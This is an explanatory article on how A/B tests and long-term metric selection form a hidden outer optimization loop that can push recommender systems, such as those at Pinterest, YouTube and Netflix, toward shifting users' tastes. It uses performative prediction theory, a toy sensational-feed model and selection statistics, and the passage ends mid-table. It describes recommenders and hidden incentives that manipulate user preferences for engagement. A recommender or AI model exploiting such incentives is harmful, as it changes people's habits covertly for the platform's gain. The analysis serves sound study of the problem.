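# A/B testing and model selection on long-term metrics as a hidden optimization loop in recommender systems

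## How recommender versions are trained, tested and chosen

A recommender system is software that selects a few posts, videos or products from a very large stock to show each user of an app or website. Most large recommenders use machine-learning models that predict what a user will do with an item in the next few moments, such as click, save or hide it. Companies train these models on records of past responses, and the training doesn't reward a model for anything that happens to the user later. But companies rarely launch a new model based on its predictions alone. Their engineers first test it on a sample of users alongside the current version, and often judge it by whether those users keep coming back. Choosing versions this way is also a form of optimization, and it takes into account later effects on users that the training leaves out. AI safety researchers have asked whether, and how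 strongly, this selection pushes recommenders towards changing people's tastes and habits for later gain.

Two terms keep the processes apart. The *inner loop* is the training that fits a model's parameters to data. The *outer loop* is any process that compares trained models or settings by their results and decides which continue. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, write out this arrangement for YouTube's video ranking as a problem with two levels. Let D be the logged data, θ the model's parameters, and Φ everything the engineers fix before training starts, from the structure of the network to the definition of a good outcome. Let L be the training loss (the error that training reduces) and M the company's main metrics, measured on live users. Then:

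inner loop: θ(Φ) = the θ that minimizes L(D; θ, Φ)

outer loop: chosen Φ = the Φ that maximizes M(θ(Φ)), within limits such as training cost

The live metrics do not appear in the loss, so they affect the parameters only through the choice of Φ. They are left out because evidence of lasting satisfaction is sparse and noisy and arrives days or weeks late, which makes it hard to train on directly. YouTube's inner loop optimizes over a longer period than most because it uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase a running total of rewards. Systems whose inner loop predicts only the next click have the same two-level structure.

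### From logged clicks to launch

Pinterest is a site where users collect images ("pins"). Its paper *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full account of the model that ranks pins for the Homefeed, the page users see when they arrive. A retrieval stage cuts billions of pins down to thousands, the ranking model scores those, and a blending stage adjusts the order to meet business requirements.

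The cycle starts with logs. Pinterest records which pins the Homefeed showed and what each user did with them, and the engineers trained on two weeks of these records, keeping a third week for evaluation. The training set held 3 billion examples from 177 million users. For each pairing of a user and a pin, the model outputs a probability for every action of interest, among them clicking, saving and hiding. Training lowers a weighted cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities lie from what happened. In its usual form, for one example:

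L = −w Σₕ vₕ [ yₕ log pₕ + (1 − yₕ) log(1 − pₕ) ]

Here pₕ is the predicted probability of action h, and yₕ is 1 if the user took that action and 0 if not. The weights w and vₕ set how much the user and the action count. The formula has no term for whether the user visits next month. But the engineers set w partly by how often a user engages with the site and adjust it to business needs, so the formula still reflects some human judgement about which users matter.

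The system orders the pins by a weighted sum of the predictions, S = Σₕ uₕ pₕ, where another set of weights, uₕ, represents how much each action is worth. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) call this kind of formula a value model in *How Platform Recommenders Work*. They found the same basic structure in every major news and social media recommender with public documentation.

Pinterest retrains the model from scratch twice a week. When the engineers did not retrain a version, its lead over the older model shrank within two weeks. Retraining by itself belongs to the inner loop because it refits the model on newer data without comparing rival versions.

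Xia and her co-workers built a candidate change to the ranking model, a module called TransAct that feeds it the user's last 100 actions. After TransAct did well on the held-back week of logs, they ran an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Each version and its users are called an *arm*. One arm had the old model and the other had the model with TransAct, and each served 1.5% of Homefeed visitors. With TransAct, saves rose by 11%, hides fell by 10%, and time spent on Pinterest rose by 2%. The company deployed the new model on the Homefeed and extended TransAct to search, related pins and notifications.

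This test shows how a long-term concern can influence a model trained on immediate responses. With TransAct, the range of interests in users' feeds narrowed by 2% to 3%. The engineers believed that narrow feeds harm long-term retention, so they changed the training to hide a random stretch of each user's latest actions, which reduced the narrowing to 1%. The loss function still did not include retention, which affected the model through the engineers' response to the test results.

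Many companies also include *long-term metrics*, measures of behaviour over weeks or months, in the readout. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, tested later changes to the same Pinterest ranker for three to four weeks, with metrics that included the numbers of daily, weekly and monthly active users. Following a single model is a simplification, since Instagram's recommendations use more than 1,000 machine-learning models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025).

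### What the engineers choose among

An A/B test can compare any two versions that a company can build. The alternatives fall mostly under these headings:

- Architecture, the structure of the network. At YouTube, a new gate that multiplies some of the ranking model's inputs raised a site-wide metric by 0.06%.
- Features, the information a model receives, such as Pinterest's sequence of 100 recent actions.
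- Label definitions, which fix what the model learns to predict. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest added a label for "shallow closeups", cases where a user opens a pin and abandons it almost at once without doing anything further.
- Weights on predicted actions. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party page on Twitter's published formula, lists a weight of 1 for a retweet and −74 for negative feedback. It also quotes the company's documentation, according to which Twitter "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics".
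- The retraining schedule, such as Pinterest's two runs a week.

Changing the labels or weights can alter what a feed favours without making any prediction more accurate. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, let an algorithm set the weights to raise one main metric, such as retention. The ranking model may then predict no further than the next click, while the formula that uses its predictions is tuned for a long-term goal.

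People no longer write all the candidate versions. At YouTube, one software agent built on a large language model proposes changes and another ranks them for live testing, while human engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar system for search ranking in which people still control the objectives, the final review and the online experiment. Such automation produces candidates faster, but they still need live tests because, as *AgentX* (2026) explains, the reward signal in industrial recommendation comes from delayed A/B results, not offline scores.

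### Changed users and hidden incentives

A *myopic learner* has a training objective that counts only the present step and ignores later effects of the learner's outputs. Pinterest's 2023 ranking model fits this definition. The definition fits slightly less well with the newer labels, because some of them credit a pin with saves the user makes later in the same session.

*User state* means anything about a user that affects later behaviour and can change in response to recommendations, such as tastes, habits, trust or mood. For example, the state of someone who joined a video site for recipes and now opens it mainly for football has changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a designer who chooses a recommender also implicitly chooses how to influence user state. Ordinary engagement metrics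 don't count changes in user state for or against a system, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. The shift can come from changes in users' beliefs and interests. For example, exposure to a fake news story can make it seem more accurate and raise interest in similar stories. The shift can also come from changes in who is in the audience. A news outlet that runs inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderates, and its recommender then learns from the readers who remain.

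A shift of this kind may be an accident or something the learning process favours. Krueger and colleagues distinguish the two cases by asking whether an incentive is present, revealed and pursued. For example, the owner of a news recommender might grade it on how accurately it predicts clicks, and some readers might be harder to predict than others.

An incentive to drive the unpredictable readers away is *present* because accuracy would rise if they left. Its presence depends on the grading and the readers, not on what the recommender does. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would, given enough capacity and training, learn to drive those readers away more often than chance, and *hidden* from any other learner. It normally stays hidden from a myopic learner, since a reader's departure improves only later scores. An outer loop that compares several recommenders after their audiences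 have had time to change, and copies the most accurate, can reveal the incentive even though the grading is the same.

The incentive is *pursued* when the recommender shows articles that drive the readers away. It may be revealed but not pursued, for instance if nobody could predict from the data which articles make people leave. A recommender's behaviour is therefore not reliable evidence of whether it has a revealed incentive to change its users. One that leaves them unchanged may have the incentive but lack the capacity or data to pursue it, and one that changes them may have no such incentive. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, even a myopic recommender pulled users' preferences towards one spot, though less strongly than a recommender trained for long-term engagement.

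### The claim, and what it requires

Much of the worry about manipulative recommenders concerns reinforcement learning over long horizons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) extends this worry to ordinary industrial practice. It argues that even without reinforcement learning, the outer loop in which a company trains, retrains and tunes short-sighted models "might exert optimization pressure towards long-term manipulative strategies", particularly the most profitable ones.

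The survey raises this as a possibility in one sentence of a broad review and includes no measurements from a working platform. For support, it cites 2020 experiments by Krueger, one of its four authors. In those experiments, population-based training, an automated outer loop that repeatedly replaces weak learners with copies of strong ones, revealed incentives that plain training had left hidden. The experiments used small artificial environments, and a company's A/B tests differ from population-based training in several ways that matter for the claim.

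The mechanism alone is also not enough to call a recommender "manipulative". Influence is any change that a recommender causes in a user's state. Whether influence is manipulation depends, according to Carroll and colleagues, on the system's incentives and intent, whether the influence is covert and whether it does harm. They describe influence that a person knows about and meaningfully agrees to as persuasion. Influence is often welcome. For example, a system that orders mathematics exercises is meant to change what students know. A push towards changing users could therefore improve their habits or worsen them, depending on which changes bring people back.

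For the outer loop of a real company to exert such a push, four conditions must hold together.

First, the candidates must differ in how they change users, though nobody has to intend the difference. TransAct's engineers wanted better predictions and got narrower feeds as a by-product. But many candidates probably differ very little in how they change users. Some of the changes that YouTube's agents found mainly shortened training time, by a factor of eight in total, and left the site-wide metric about the same.

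A test also misses any effect that doesn't show up in its metric before the test ends. When Wang and colleagues at Pinterest first penalized shallow closeups, they used a one-second cut-off for everyone, and the overall Homefeed metrics improved. Longer measurement then showed retention falling among less active users. A company that had stopped at the early results would have kept the version that lowered these users' retention. The team instead adopted a shorter cut-off for them, and in a month-long test the trends in active users were positive for both groups. Netflix has a similar problem. Its engineers have described testing a change offline, then in an A/B test, and then deploying it to all users. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) notes that because Netflix subscribers pay by the month, the system may take a long time to settle after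 a change. Companies often use *surrogates*, short-term measurements that predict a long-term effect, but a surrogate must also reflect the change in users during the test.

Selection must be strong enough to overcome noise in the test results. Wang and colleagues at YouTube list seven improvements to one of the site's main pages, with effects on the site-wide metric between −0.02% and +0.06%. For three of the seven, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. If a change in users' tastes accounts for only a fraction of such a small effect, it is hard to distinguish from chance in a single test. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post that makes a parallel argument about chatbots, compares the procedure to evolution because only updates that improve retention are kept. But it describes the total optimization power as low, with one bit of information (keep or reject) per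 proposed update.

Finally, the traits that made a version win must carry over into the next round. When Pinterest retrains its ranking model from scratch, it discards the learned parameters, so a useful quirk in them does not pass directly to the next model. It keeps the architecture, features and labels, along with the weights used to combine the model's predictions of user actions. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a separate Pinterest system that selects these weights for each request. Engineers can normally retrain the ranking model without changing that system, so a tendency to select certain weights can outlast many generations of the model.

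## Theory: why choosing by deployed results differs from retraining

Retraining and A/B testing both respond to what users do. Retraining fits the next model to data that the current model helped to produce, while an A/B test compares how people behaved under two deployed versions. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory that dates from 2020, formalizes this difference and shows that the two procedures can lead to different models.

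A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper also gives recommendation as an example.

### Where retraining settles

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, z for one record of a user's behaviour, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on that record. Standard theory assumes that the records come from the same distribution whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that will appear once model θ is in use. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

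PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

A change in θ affects this average in two ways. It changes how well the model fits a given set of records, and it changes the records. Retraining takes account of the fit alone. In its idealized form, *repeated risk minimization*, a company collects data under its current model θₜ and then computes:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θₜ)

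Retraining evaluates every candidate for θₜ₊₁ on the same records, collected under the old model, so it ignores how each candidate would affect users. If the sequence of models settles, it reaches a *performatively stable* model, which retraining would leave unchanged because it is already best for the data its own deployment produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, so it does best when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

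Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and the data don't react too strongly to the model. Strongly convex means that the loss curves upwards at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Smooth means that the slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. The limit on the data's reaction is ε: when the parameters change by some distance, the distribution may shift by at most ε times that distance. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β.

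If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. For example, if the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts 0.5 or more and always 1 when it predicts less, the model's prediction will alternate between 1 and 0 forever as it is retrained.

Retraining with a better algorithm still leads toward stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows this for learners that update continually and whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model on the data that actually arrived. The result holds even in settings such as music platforms, where today's data may depend on every model used so far.

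### A feed that changes tastes

A small example puts numbers on the difference between a stable and an optimal model. It is an invention for this purpose: no published source contains it, and its numbers describe no real platform. A feed shows a share θ of sensational items, and s measures users' current taste for them. Average engagement is:

1 + sθ − θ²/2

Sensational items earn more engagement when the taste for them is stronger, but they also crowd out other things that people want, hence the subtracted term. A myopic learner takes s as given, and its best choice is then θ = s. Over time, however, tastes adapt to what the feed shows:

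s = 0.2 + 0.25θ

If the feed starts with no sensational items, the taste for them is 0.2, so the first round of training sets their share at 0.2. Tastes rise to 0.25 in response, and the next round sets the share at 0.25. The share then rises to 0.263 and continues towards 0.267, the stable point, where the share equals the taste it produces and retraining no longer changes it.

Substituting the formula for tastes into the formula for engagement gives long-run engagement of 1 + 0.2θ − 0.25θ², which peaks at the optimal point, θ = 0.4. The optimal feed has 50% more sensational items than the stable one, but its engagement is only 0.4% higher, at 1.040 compared with 1.036.

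Data from the stable feed would count against moving to a share of 0.4. With tastes still at 0.267, that share gives engagement of only 1.027, and it overtakes the stable feed only after users have come to like sensational items more. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), separates these effects into *learning*, doing well under current conditions, and *steering*, moving the conditions to where better results are possible. In the feed, the move to 0.4 lowers engagement by 0.009 through learning and raises it by 0.013 through steering. The survey compares stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model collects never contradict it.

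The possible gain from steering depends on how much a company can change its users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *performative power* and define it as the largest average change in users' data that any of the company's available actions could cause. Under suitable conditions, the gap in risk between a conventionally trained model and the optimal one is at most a constant times this power.

### How far apart the two points can be

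Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal model, where L measures how fast the loss can change with the data. For the feed, this limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.133. The result suggests that retraining ends near the optimum if users react weakly enough.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that the limit is often too loose to be of any use. They constructed a case in which the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2 and every record takes the value z = εθ. The performative risk then simplifies to:

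PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Retraining has its stable point at θ = 0. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and θ = 0 has the highest risk of any model. If ε is also less than γ/β, retraining reliably converges to this worst model. The difference in risk between it and the best model can be made arbitrarily large by widening the allowed range of parameters.

The sensational feed has the same form, with β = γ = 1, ε = 0.25 and an added starting taste of 0.2. Its feedback is weak enough that the two points stay fairly close. If tastes instead followed s = 0.2 + 0.6θ, retraining would settle at a sensational share of 0.5, with engagement of 1.125. Long-run engagement would keep rising beyond that share, reaching 1.3 when every item is sensational.

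Miller and colleagues also describe what happens when a company adds a penalty for unwelcome changes in the population. Suppose the company subtracts 0.1s from the feed's objective to penalize encouraging the taste. Retraining treats the current s as fixed, so the penalty is the same for every candidate and the feed still settles at 0.267. The long-run optimum falls from 0.4 to 0.35. A penalty that depends only on the state of users therefore has no effect on retraining, but it does affect a process that compares deployed results.

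The theory shows that a gap between retraining and the optimum can exist, but it doesn't estimate the gap's size on any platform. The supporting experiments are simulations. In one, by Miller and colleagues, loan applicants adjusted their finances in response to a credit-scoring model. Methods that aimed at the optimum produced more accurate models than retraining did, even when applicants reacted very weakly. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, knew of no study that had built a distribution map by deploying a series of real models and recording the data that followed.

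### What an A/B test measures

Suppose a company tests version A against version B until the users in both arms have stopped changing. The records from the two arms are then samples from D(A) and D(B), respectively. The average result in each arm therefore estimates how well that version performs on the data it produces, a quantity that retraining leaves out. If the company keeps the better version and tests it against a new one, it is searching for the performative optimum.

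Choosing models by their deployed results requires no theory of how users change. Following a gradient, the usual method, would require knowing how the data respond to each parameter, which a company rarely knows. Derivative-free optimization instead deploys slightly altered models, measures the results, and moves towards the alterations that did well. Miller and colleagues tested a version that makes random alterations and weights each one by its result. An engineer who tries two values of a ranking weight and keeps the better one is doing the same thing more crudely.

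General derivative-free methods, which rely on trials of this kind, need a number of samples that grows roughly as d²/Δ² to get within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is the number of adjustable quantities. This is impractical for the millions of parameters inside a ranking model but feasible for a handful of weights, so it makes sense to fit the parameters in the inner loop and tune the weights in the outer loop.

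The search may also stop before it reaches the best model. Small steps reach it reliably only if the performative risk has a single local minimum, and the risk can have several even when the loss is simple. Zhao (2022) points out in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* that methods that search more widely must explore the entire range of parameters, which is often not feasible. Even if users did not change, winning versions might differ from the stable model, because a test metric such as retention is a different goal from predicting clicks.

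Small tests are also limited because their users see items from the same creators as everyone else, and those creators respond mainly to the version that most people have. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report two examples from their experience at Roblox, a gaming platform. A new thumbnail format made no significant difference in tests but raised key metrics after launch, possibly because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Changes to the weights in ranking objectives also did consistently better after launch than before. They give no figures, but their account fits this explanation. A test arm with 1% of users can show the full change in those users' tastes, but only a fraction of the response from creators. Choosing versions by small tests should therefore favour those that improve results by changing users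 over those that do so by changing what creators make.

### Test length and the speed of change

Suppose the feed's engineers add a boost b to the share the model recommends, so that θ = s + b. In the two-level problem Wang and colleagues wrote for YouTube, b would belong to Φ, the settings fixed before training. The model still tracks users' changing tastes, and the feed settles at θ = (0.2 + b)/0.75. A boost of 0.1 brings it to 0.4, the long-run peak.

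Whether the company finds that boost depends on how long the test runs. If the test ends before tastes move, engagement in each arm is 1 + s²/2 − b²/2, with the same s in every arm. Any boost, positive or negative, then lowers engagement, so the company picks b = 0. If a test with the same model, users and metric lasts until tastes have settled, the arm with b = 0.1 does best.

Most tests would fall somewhere between. Let f be the fraction of the adaptation that happens within a test, and suppose that each arm shows a fixed share. Tastes begin at the level s₀ that they reached under the old share θ₀, and in an arm with share θ they move to s₀ + 0.25f(θ − θ₀). The company keeps the share with the highest engagement at the end of the test, and tastes settle fully before the next one begins. The series of tests comes to rest when the current share beats every alternative, which happens at:

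θ = 0.2 / (1 − 0.25(1 + f))

| Fraction of adaptation within each test (f) | Share where repeated tests settle | Equivalent boost (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.276 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.291 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

When tests contain half the adaptation (f = 0.5), successive winners move from the stable point of 0.267 to 0.311, 0.319 and then 0.320, which is 40% of the way to the optimum. (If the model retrains during each test instead of showing a fixed share, the series ends at 0.33.) Each test starts from tastes that earlier winners have already changed, so a series of partial tests can go further than any one of them. This accumulation matters more when feedback is stronger. If tastes followed s = 0.2 + 0.6θ, tests that contained only a third of the adaptation would take the feed to a share of 1 after enough rounds.

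One model in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) can be used to relate f to elapsed time. In each period, the population covers a fixed fraction δ of the remaining distance to its new state, so after k periods f = 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. If tastes covered 2% of the remaining distance each day, about a quarter of the change would have happened by the end of a two-week test and about half by the end of a five-week test. A metric averaged over the whole test would capture less of the change, because it includes the early days, when tastes have moved little. The speed of adjustment varies widely between settings. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic adjusts to a new navigation system within hours, whereas loan applicants may take years to adjust to a new credit model.

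Brown and colleagues proved that retraining still converges to a stable point when the population reacts slowly, under conditions similar to the original ones. However, the slow reaction makes it harder to search for the optimum. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) explains that one deployment is no longer enough to measure a model's long-term loss, so ordinary derivative-free search works only if the company waits a long time after each trial. The paper's own algorithm avoids the wait by using recent deployments to estimate how the population responds and extrapolating to where it will end up. A company that judges tests by surrogates is attempting something similar, and a good surrogate would raise the effective f of a short test.

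Selection can also change which users stay, without changing anyone's taste. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) describes a recommender that serves two equally common types of user and cannot tell them apart. One category of items pleases about 80% of either type. The other pleases 95% of the first type and 10% of the second. A myopic recommender always chooses the popular category. But if users leave after an item they dislike, the divisive category earns more than twice as many liked items in the long run, because the second type leaves quickly and the first stays for a long time. With these numbers, an A/B test that counted liked items per assigned user would favour the popular category if it covered up to eight recommendations, and the divisive one if it covered nine or more. In other cases of the same model, the myopic policy falls short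 of the best one by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Pressure without planning

At b = 0.1, as at b = 0, the model inside the feed estimates how much users like sensational items now. It does not predict that showing more of them will strengthen the taste. The engineers don't need that prediction either, since they only have to compare engagement in two arms. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to change tastes stays hidden from the learner, but sufficiently long tests reveal it to the pipeline as a whole. The pressure to change tastes comes from the company's rule for choosing which settings to keep.

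A system that plans would contain an explicit prediction of how people will change in response to it. Miller and colleagues propose one for cases where the data respond linearly to the model's parameters. It first deploys a range of models to measure how the population reacts, then uses the measurements to calculate which model will do best after the reaction. The boosted feed can arrive at the same share of sensational items, but its model only predicts current tastes. To find out why the boost is 0.1, one would have to read the record of past tests.

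Replacing a far-sighted model with a myopic one therefore removes planning, but not necessarily the pressure to change users. Planning is more efficient, however. In the linear case, the number of samples needed grows as d/Δ with Miller and colleagues' method and as d²/Δ² with blind trials. A pipeline without planning should approach the optimum more slowly, and may never reach it if its engineers run few tests or often change other parts of the system.

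The pressure also affects only behaviours that the adjustable settings can produce. If the feed's engineers had no boost to adjust and tested only fonts and loading speeds, the share of sensational items would stay at 0.267 however long the tests lasted. But the relevant setting need not be obvious from its name. Suppose sensational posts attract more comments, and each 0.1 of extra weight on predicted comments adds 0.05 to their share before tastes respond. If the weight had no other effects, long tests would favour increasing it by 0.2, even though nobody had decided to promote sensational material.

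The optimum need not be bad for users. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (2022) applies algorithms that seek the optimum to data from a parking-price trial in San Francisco, with a simulated response from drivers. Accounting for this response lowered expected costs for both drivers and the institution that set the prices.

### If users react against the feed

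The example assumes that exposure strengthens the taste for sensational items. Real users might instead tire of them or come to distrust the feed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar distinction between self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions. A video may get more views because a site expected it to be popular, while drivers may crowd a road because an app predicted it would be clear. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a person who clicks less and less to resist a recommender's influence on their opinions. This person's opinions drift less in the long run, and the recommender loses the clicks. If many users behaved this way, a version that pushed their opinions would do worse in a long enough test.

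A negative coefficient puts this reaction into the feed:

s = 0.2 − 0.25θ

With the coefficient reversed, retraining settles at a share of 0.16, and long-run engagement peaks at 0.133. The best boost is −0.033, so choosing by long tests now leads to fewer sensational items than retraining alone, where before it led to more. If half the adaptation happens within each test, repeated tests settle at 0.145.

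Selection by long tests raises users' taste for sensational items in both feeds. It rises from 0.267 to 0.3 in the original feed and from 0.16 to 0.167 in the reversed feed, where showing such items less often keeps people from tiring of them. Stronger taste means more engagement in both cases, so the tests select whichever share of sensational items produces it. Fatigue and distrust therefore change how often the feed shows these items, but selection still pushes users toward a stronger taste for them.

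The sign may also differ from person to person, and measuring it requires long field experiments. Suppose that half of all users grow fonder of sensational items with exposure and half grow tired of them, with coefficients of 0.25 and −0.25. If everyone must get the same boost, long tests select one of about 0.03, well below the 0.1 that would suit the first half alone. A pipeline that tunes a few shared settings averages over these differences, whereas one that sets weights for each request, as Pinterest's newer system does, could learn a separate boost for each group.

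## Statistical theory: how hard can experiments push?

In the feed example, engineers could see exactly which arm did best. Real tests measure small differences with error, so companies sometimes launch a version that won by luck. The statistics of selection give the average change that remains after accounting for luck, both in the metric and in things nobody measures.

### The gain from one choice

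Suppose a company tests n candidate versions and launches the one with the best measured result. The candidates' true effects on the metric follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The test adds a random error with standard deviation σ, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²).

Let E[max of n] be the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. The winner's measured effect then averages E[max of n] × √(τ² + σ²). Real differences make up a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the variance in measured effects, and on average the same fraction of the winner's lead is real:

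expected true gain = E[max of n] × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With ten candidates, E[max of n] is 1.54. If τ and σ are both 0.1%, the winner's measured effect averages 0.22% and its true effect averages 0.11%. The other half of the measured effect is luck, and statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*.

Each added candidate helps less than the one before, since E[max of n] is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. More candidates can even lower the expected gain if the arms share a fixed pool of users. Splitting the users of ten arms among a hundred arms would raise σ from 0.1% to 0.32% and reduce the expected gain to 0.08%.

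Many tests have only one candidate, which the company either launches or drops. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for the value of a test when true effects follow a bell curve. If the average candidate has no effect and the company launches every candidate with a positive result, 0.40 replaces E[max of n] in the formula above, and the gain per test is 0.028%. If the company also requires statistical significance at the usual 5% level, the gain falls to 0.011%, because the company then drops many small but real improvements.

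### A trait that nobody measures

A candidate can also change something that no metric records, such as how much sensational material people see. Let ρ be the correlation, across candidates, between the true effect on the metric and the effect on this trait. Choosing by the metric then moves the trait too:

expected shift = ρ × E[max of n] × τ / √(τ² + σ²)

The shift is measured in standard deviations of the candidates' effects on the trait. With ρ = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, it is 0.22 per round. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation at Netflix to find how much a company gains on its main metric when it picks winners by another metric that shows differences more clearly. The same arithmetic applies when the company ignores the quantity that moves along with the chosen metric.

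A shift of 0.22 standard deviations may be tiny in practice. Suppose the candidates' effects on the share of sensational items have a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. Each round then raises the share by about 0.004 points, and moving the feed from its stable share of 26.7% to the long-run optimum of 40% would take some 3,100 rounds. A company that tested the boost itself for long enough could reach 40% in one round. How hard experiments push the feed therefore depends heavily on whether any candidate changes the relevant setting directly.

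It also depends on ρ, which is hard to estimate even for two quantities that a company records. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) explains why. People who click more may also stay subscribed longer, whatever version they see. Chance differences between arms then make the measured effects on clicks and retention rise and fall together, even if no version that raises clicks improves retention. Adding more tests doesn't remove this bias, but the paper's corrected estimators can recover the true relation from many weak tests if every test records both quantities. For an unrecorded trait, ρ is a guess, and the 0.2 used here is only an illustration.

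### Many rounds

If each winner becomes the starting point for the next round and the effects add up, 100 rounds raise the metric by about 11% and shift the trait by 22 standard deviations.

The trait would also drift if the company chose winners at random. Chance movements partly cancel, so the typical total drift grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the shift from selection grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a single round, chance moves the trait almost five times as far as selection does. The shift from selection equals the typical drift after about 21 rounds and is twice as large after 85. Selection that is too weak to notice in any one launch can therefore determine where the trait ends up after many launches.

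These totals are usually upper estimates because they rest on three assumptions.

- Every round brings fresh variation. In practice, engineers use up the best ideas. If the shift shrank by 1% each round, the total could never exceed 22 standard deviations, compared with 218 after 1,000 rounds without any shrinkage.
- Effects add up. Two changes that both win by sending more notifications may be worth little more together than either is alone. Chou and colleagues make a similar assumption, that one launch does not alter the effects of others, and consider it reasonable for Netflix's many modest changes.
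- The correlation stays the same. If users tire of sensational items, a version with more of them may stop winning, and ρ can fall to zero or turn negative.

The exception is a product in which changes reinforce each other. In the feed with strong feedback, each increase in sensational items made the next one more attractive, so adding up the effects of the individual changes would underestimate their combined effect.

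### What real tests look like

Tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing provide a check on the bell-curve assumption. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a draft of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), analysed 1,466 of these tests, with an average of about 20 million users each. The main metric was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Measured effects on this metric had a standard deviation of 0.063%, with an average standard error of 0.029%. Removing the noise leaves a τ of roughly 0.056%, about twice the standard error.

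That ratio is misleading because a few tests produce most of the spread. The middle half of the measured effects covers a range of 0.036%, slightly less than error alone would produce. One test with a measured gain of 1.525% accounts for 40% of the variance across all 1,466 tests.

A distribution has *fat tails* when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The curve that best fits Bing's success rate has tails so fat that its variance is infinite. As a result, τ has no settled value and the selection formula overstates typical gains. With τ at 0.056% and perfect measurement, the formula predicts that screening 1,000 ideas would raise the success rate by about 22%, while Azevedo and colleagues' fitted curve gives 6%.

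In a later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), Azevedo and three co-authors cite evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay as well as Bing. Given such tails, they advise companies to discount small measured gains heavily, since most are due to luck, and to take very large ones nearly at face value. If most real gains come from a few big winners, the unmeasured trait moves in jumps, and its direction depends on how those few versions affect users. Engineers are also more likely to examine a launch with an extraordinary result than one of many launches worth 0.02% each.

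By contrast, noise could explain nearly all the differences between tests on Bing's two long-run metrics, which measure overall engagement. Measured effects on one had a standard deviation of 0.158%, equal to the average standard error. On the other, the standard deviation was 0.083% and the average standard error was 0.092%. Bing's engineers considered these metrics more important than the success rate, but they based most launch decisions on short-run metrics because they could rarely detect a change in the long-run ones.

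Chou (2026) reports in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that at Netflix, too, most product changes affect retention too little for anything but a very large test to detect. The paper studies a programme of 15 tests that aims to increase an outcome called plays, with clicks as an early signal. The spread of measured effects was about 12 times the standard error for clicks and about twice for plays.

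The table shows how much selection on such metrics would shift an unmeasured trait if the company picked the best of ten candidates and ρ were 0.2. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the error is ten times the true spread.

| Metric used to choose | Measured spread ÷ error | Shift in trait per round (standard deviations) | Rounds until the shift is twice the typical drift |
|---|---|---|---|
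| Netflix clicks | 12 | 0.31 | 43 |
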